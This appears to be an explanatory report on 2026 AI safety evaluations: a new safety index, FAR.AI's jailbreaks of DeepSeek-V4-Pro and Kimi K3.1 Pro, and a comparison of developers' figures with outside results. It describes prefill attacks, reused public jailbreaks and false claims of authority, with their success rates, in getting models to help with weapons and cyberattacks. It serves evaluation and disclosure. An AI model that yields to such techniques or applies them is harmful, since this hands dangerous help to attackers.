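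Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with results for 56 models. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones it answers, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. Four of its five evaluations are based on public benchmarks. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques.

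This fifth evaluation is close to a first-generation test by design. The company calls the index a starting point and plans to cover "more sophisticated adversarial techniques" in future versions. Common techniques aren't necessarily old, but developers have had more opportunity to train against them. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model resists casual misuse than that it resists a determined attacker. Readers interested in jailbreaks will also want to look at the fifth evaluation separately, because a model that handles ordinary requests well can have a good overall score and still be easy to jailbreak.

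Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models without safety classifiers, because someone who downloads a model can leave those out. This is realistic, but it means the index compares one company's complete system with another's bare model, so an open model's lower score doesn't prove that its developer trained it less carefully.

### An old jailbreak on a new DeepSeek model

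Public jailbreaks can keep working on models released after the one they were written for. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three simple types of attack got past its refusals almost every time.

| Type of attack | ASR (%) | Attacker's time |
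|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 15 minutes |
| False claim of authority | 99.6 | 45 minutes |
| Prefilling the answer | 99.6 | 150 minutes |

The oldest attack took the least time and worked best. It had been shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, and FAR.AI used it verbatim. DeepSeek could have found this weakness before release by testing the jailbreaks already circulating for its previous model. For the leaderboard, by contrast, Timm and colleagues rewrote public prompts because they expected companies to have blocked the exact versions.

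The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks produced more than superficial compliance.

Developers can usually fix a jailbreak on their own service once they know about it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find. (Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.) Even with a perfect reporting system, a developer could not fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

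### Prefilling and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This avoids the search GCG needs to find a suffix that makes the model start by agreeing, but the attacker must be able to write into the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this.

Prefilling was well known as an attack by the autumn of 2026. In February 2026, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine presented what they called the largest study of it so far, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They pointed out that open-weight models have to rely mainly on their own training, whereas closed models typically have external defences too. FAR.AI used prefilling again in May, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

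Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) appeared 16 days later. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the team began each of the model's answers with the same short text, compliance rose to as much as 99.4%. The attack worked in every domain tested, including chemical, biological and cyber threats.

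Kimi would have looked almost perfectly safe in a test with no attack, but a single test with a familiar attack, without any stronger successor, was enough to show that it wasn't. For models with safeguards this weak, the more urgent problem is that developers don't fix known weaknesses.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had failed an even easier test. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British and American institutes found that the model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations "without pushback". *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) dates their preliminary assessment to 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights.

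A model with poor safeguards can still be less dangerous than a more capable model with better ones. In the institutes' simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. An attacker may have to choose between a weaker model that complies readily and a stronger one that first needs a jailbreak.

### Developers' figures beside outside ones

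The table pairs developers' statements from 2026 with outside results for the same models.

| Model | Developer's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive prompt injections against coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time | FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect prompt injections succeeded 3.77% of the time | FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak |
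| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak resistance had worsened | Gray Swan measured 1.4% (chemical) and 2.9% (biological) per attempt |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot had reduced its offensive cyber abilities | FAR.AI got compliance with up to 99.4% of harmful requests |

The developers' and FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both good, but the developers' figures cover prompt injection and FAR.AI's cover jailbreaks. FAR.AI sent ordinary chat messages and didn't test agents, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the developers' figures.

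The two results for GPT-6.2 Astra are more comparable, since both concern jailbreaks. OpenAI reported a decline in robustness from its own earlier models, while Gray Swan found low attack success rates, which can be compared with those for other companies' models. Both findings can be true, because Astra could be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor and still be harder to jailbreak than Gemini 4 Neon.

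Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, described the model's capabilities, while FAR.AI measured its compliance with harmful requests. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities amid growing fears about AI-assisted hacking. If the reduction worked, a jailbreak can't easily restore the lost skill, and a compliant answer about hacking may be less useful than one from a more capable model. But reducing hacking ability offers no protection when the same few lines of text get the model to help with chemical and biological weapons.
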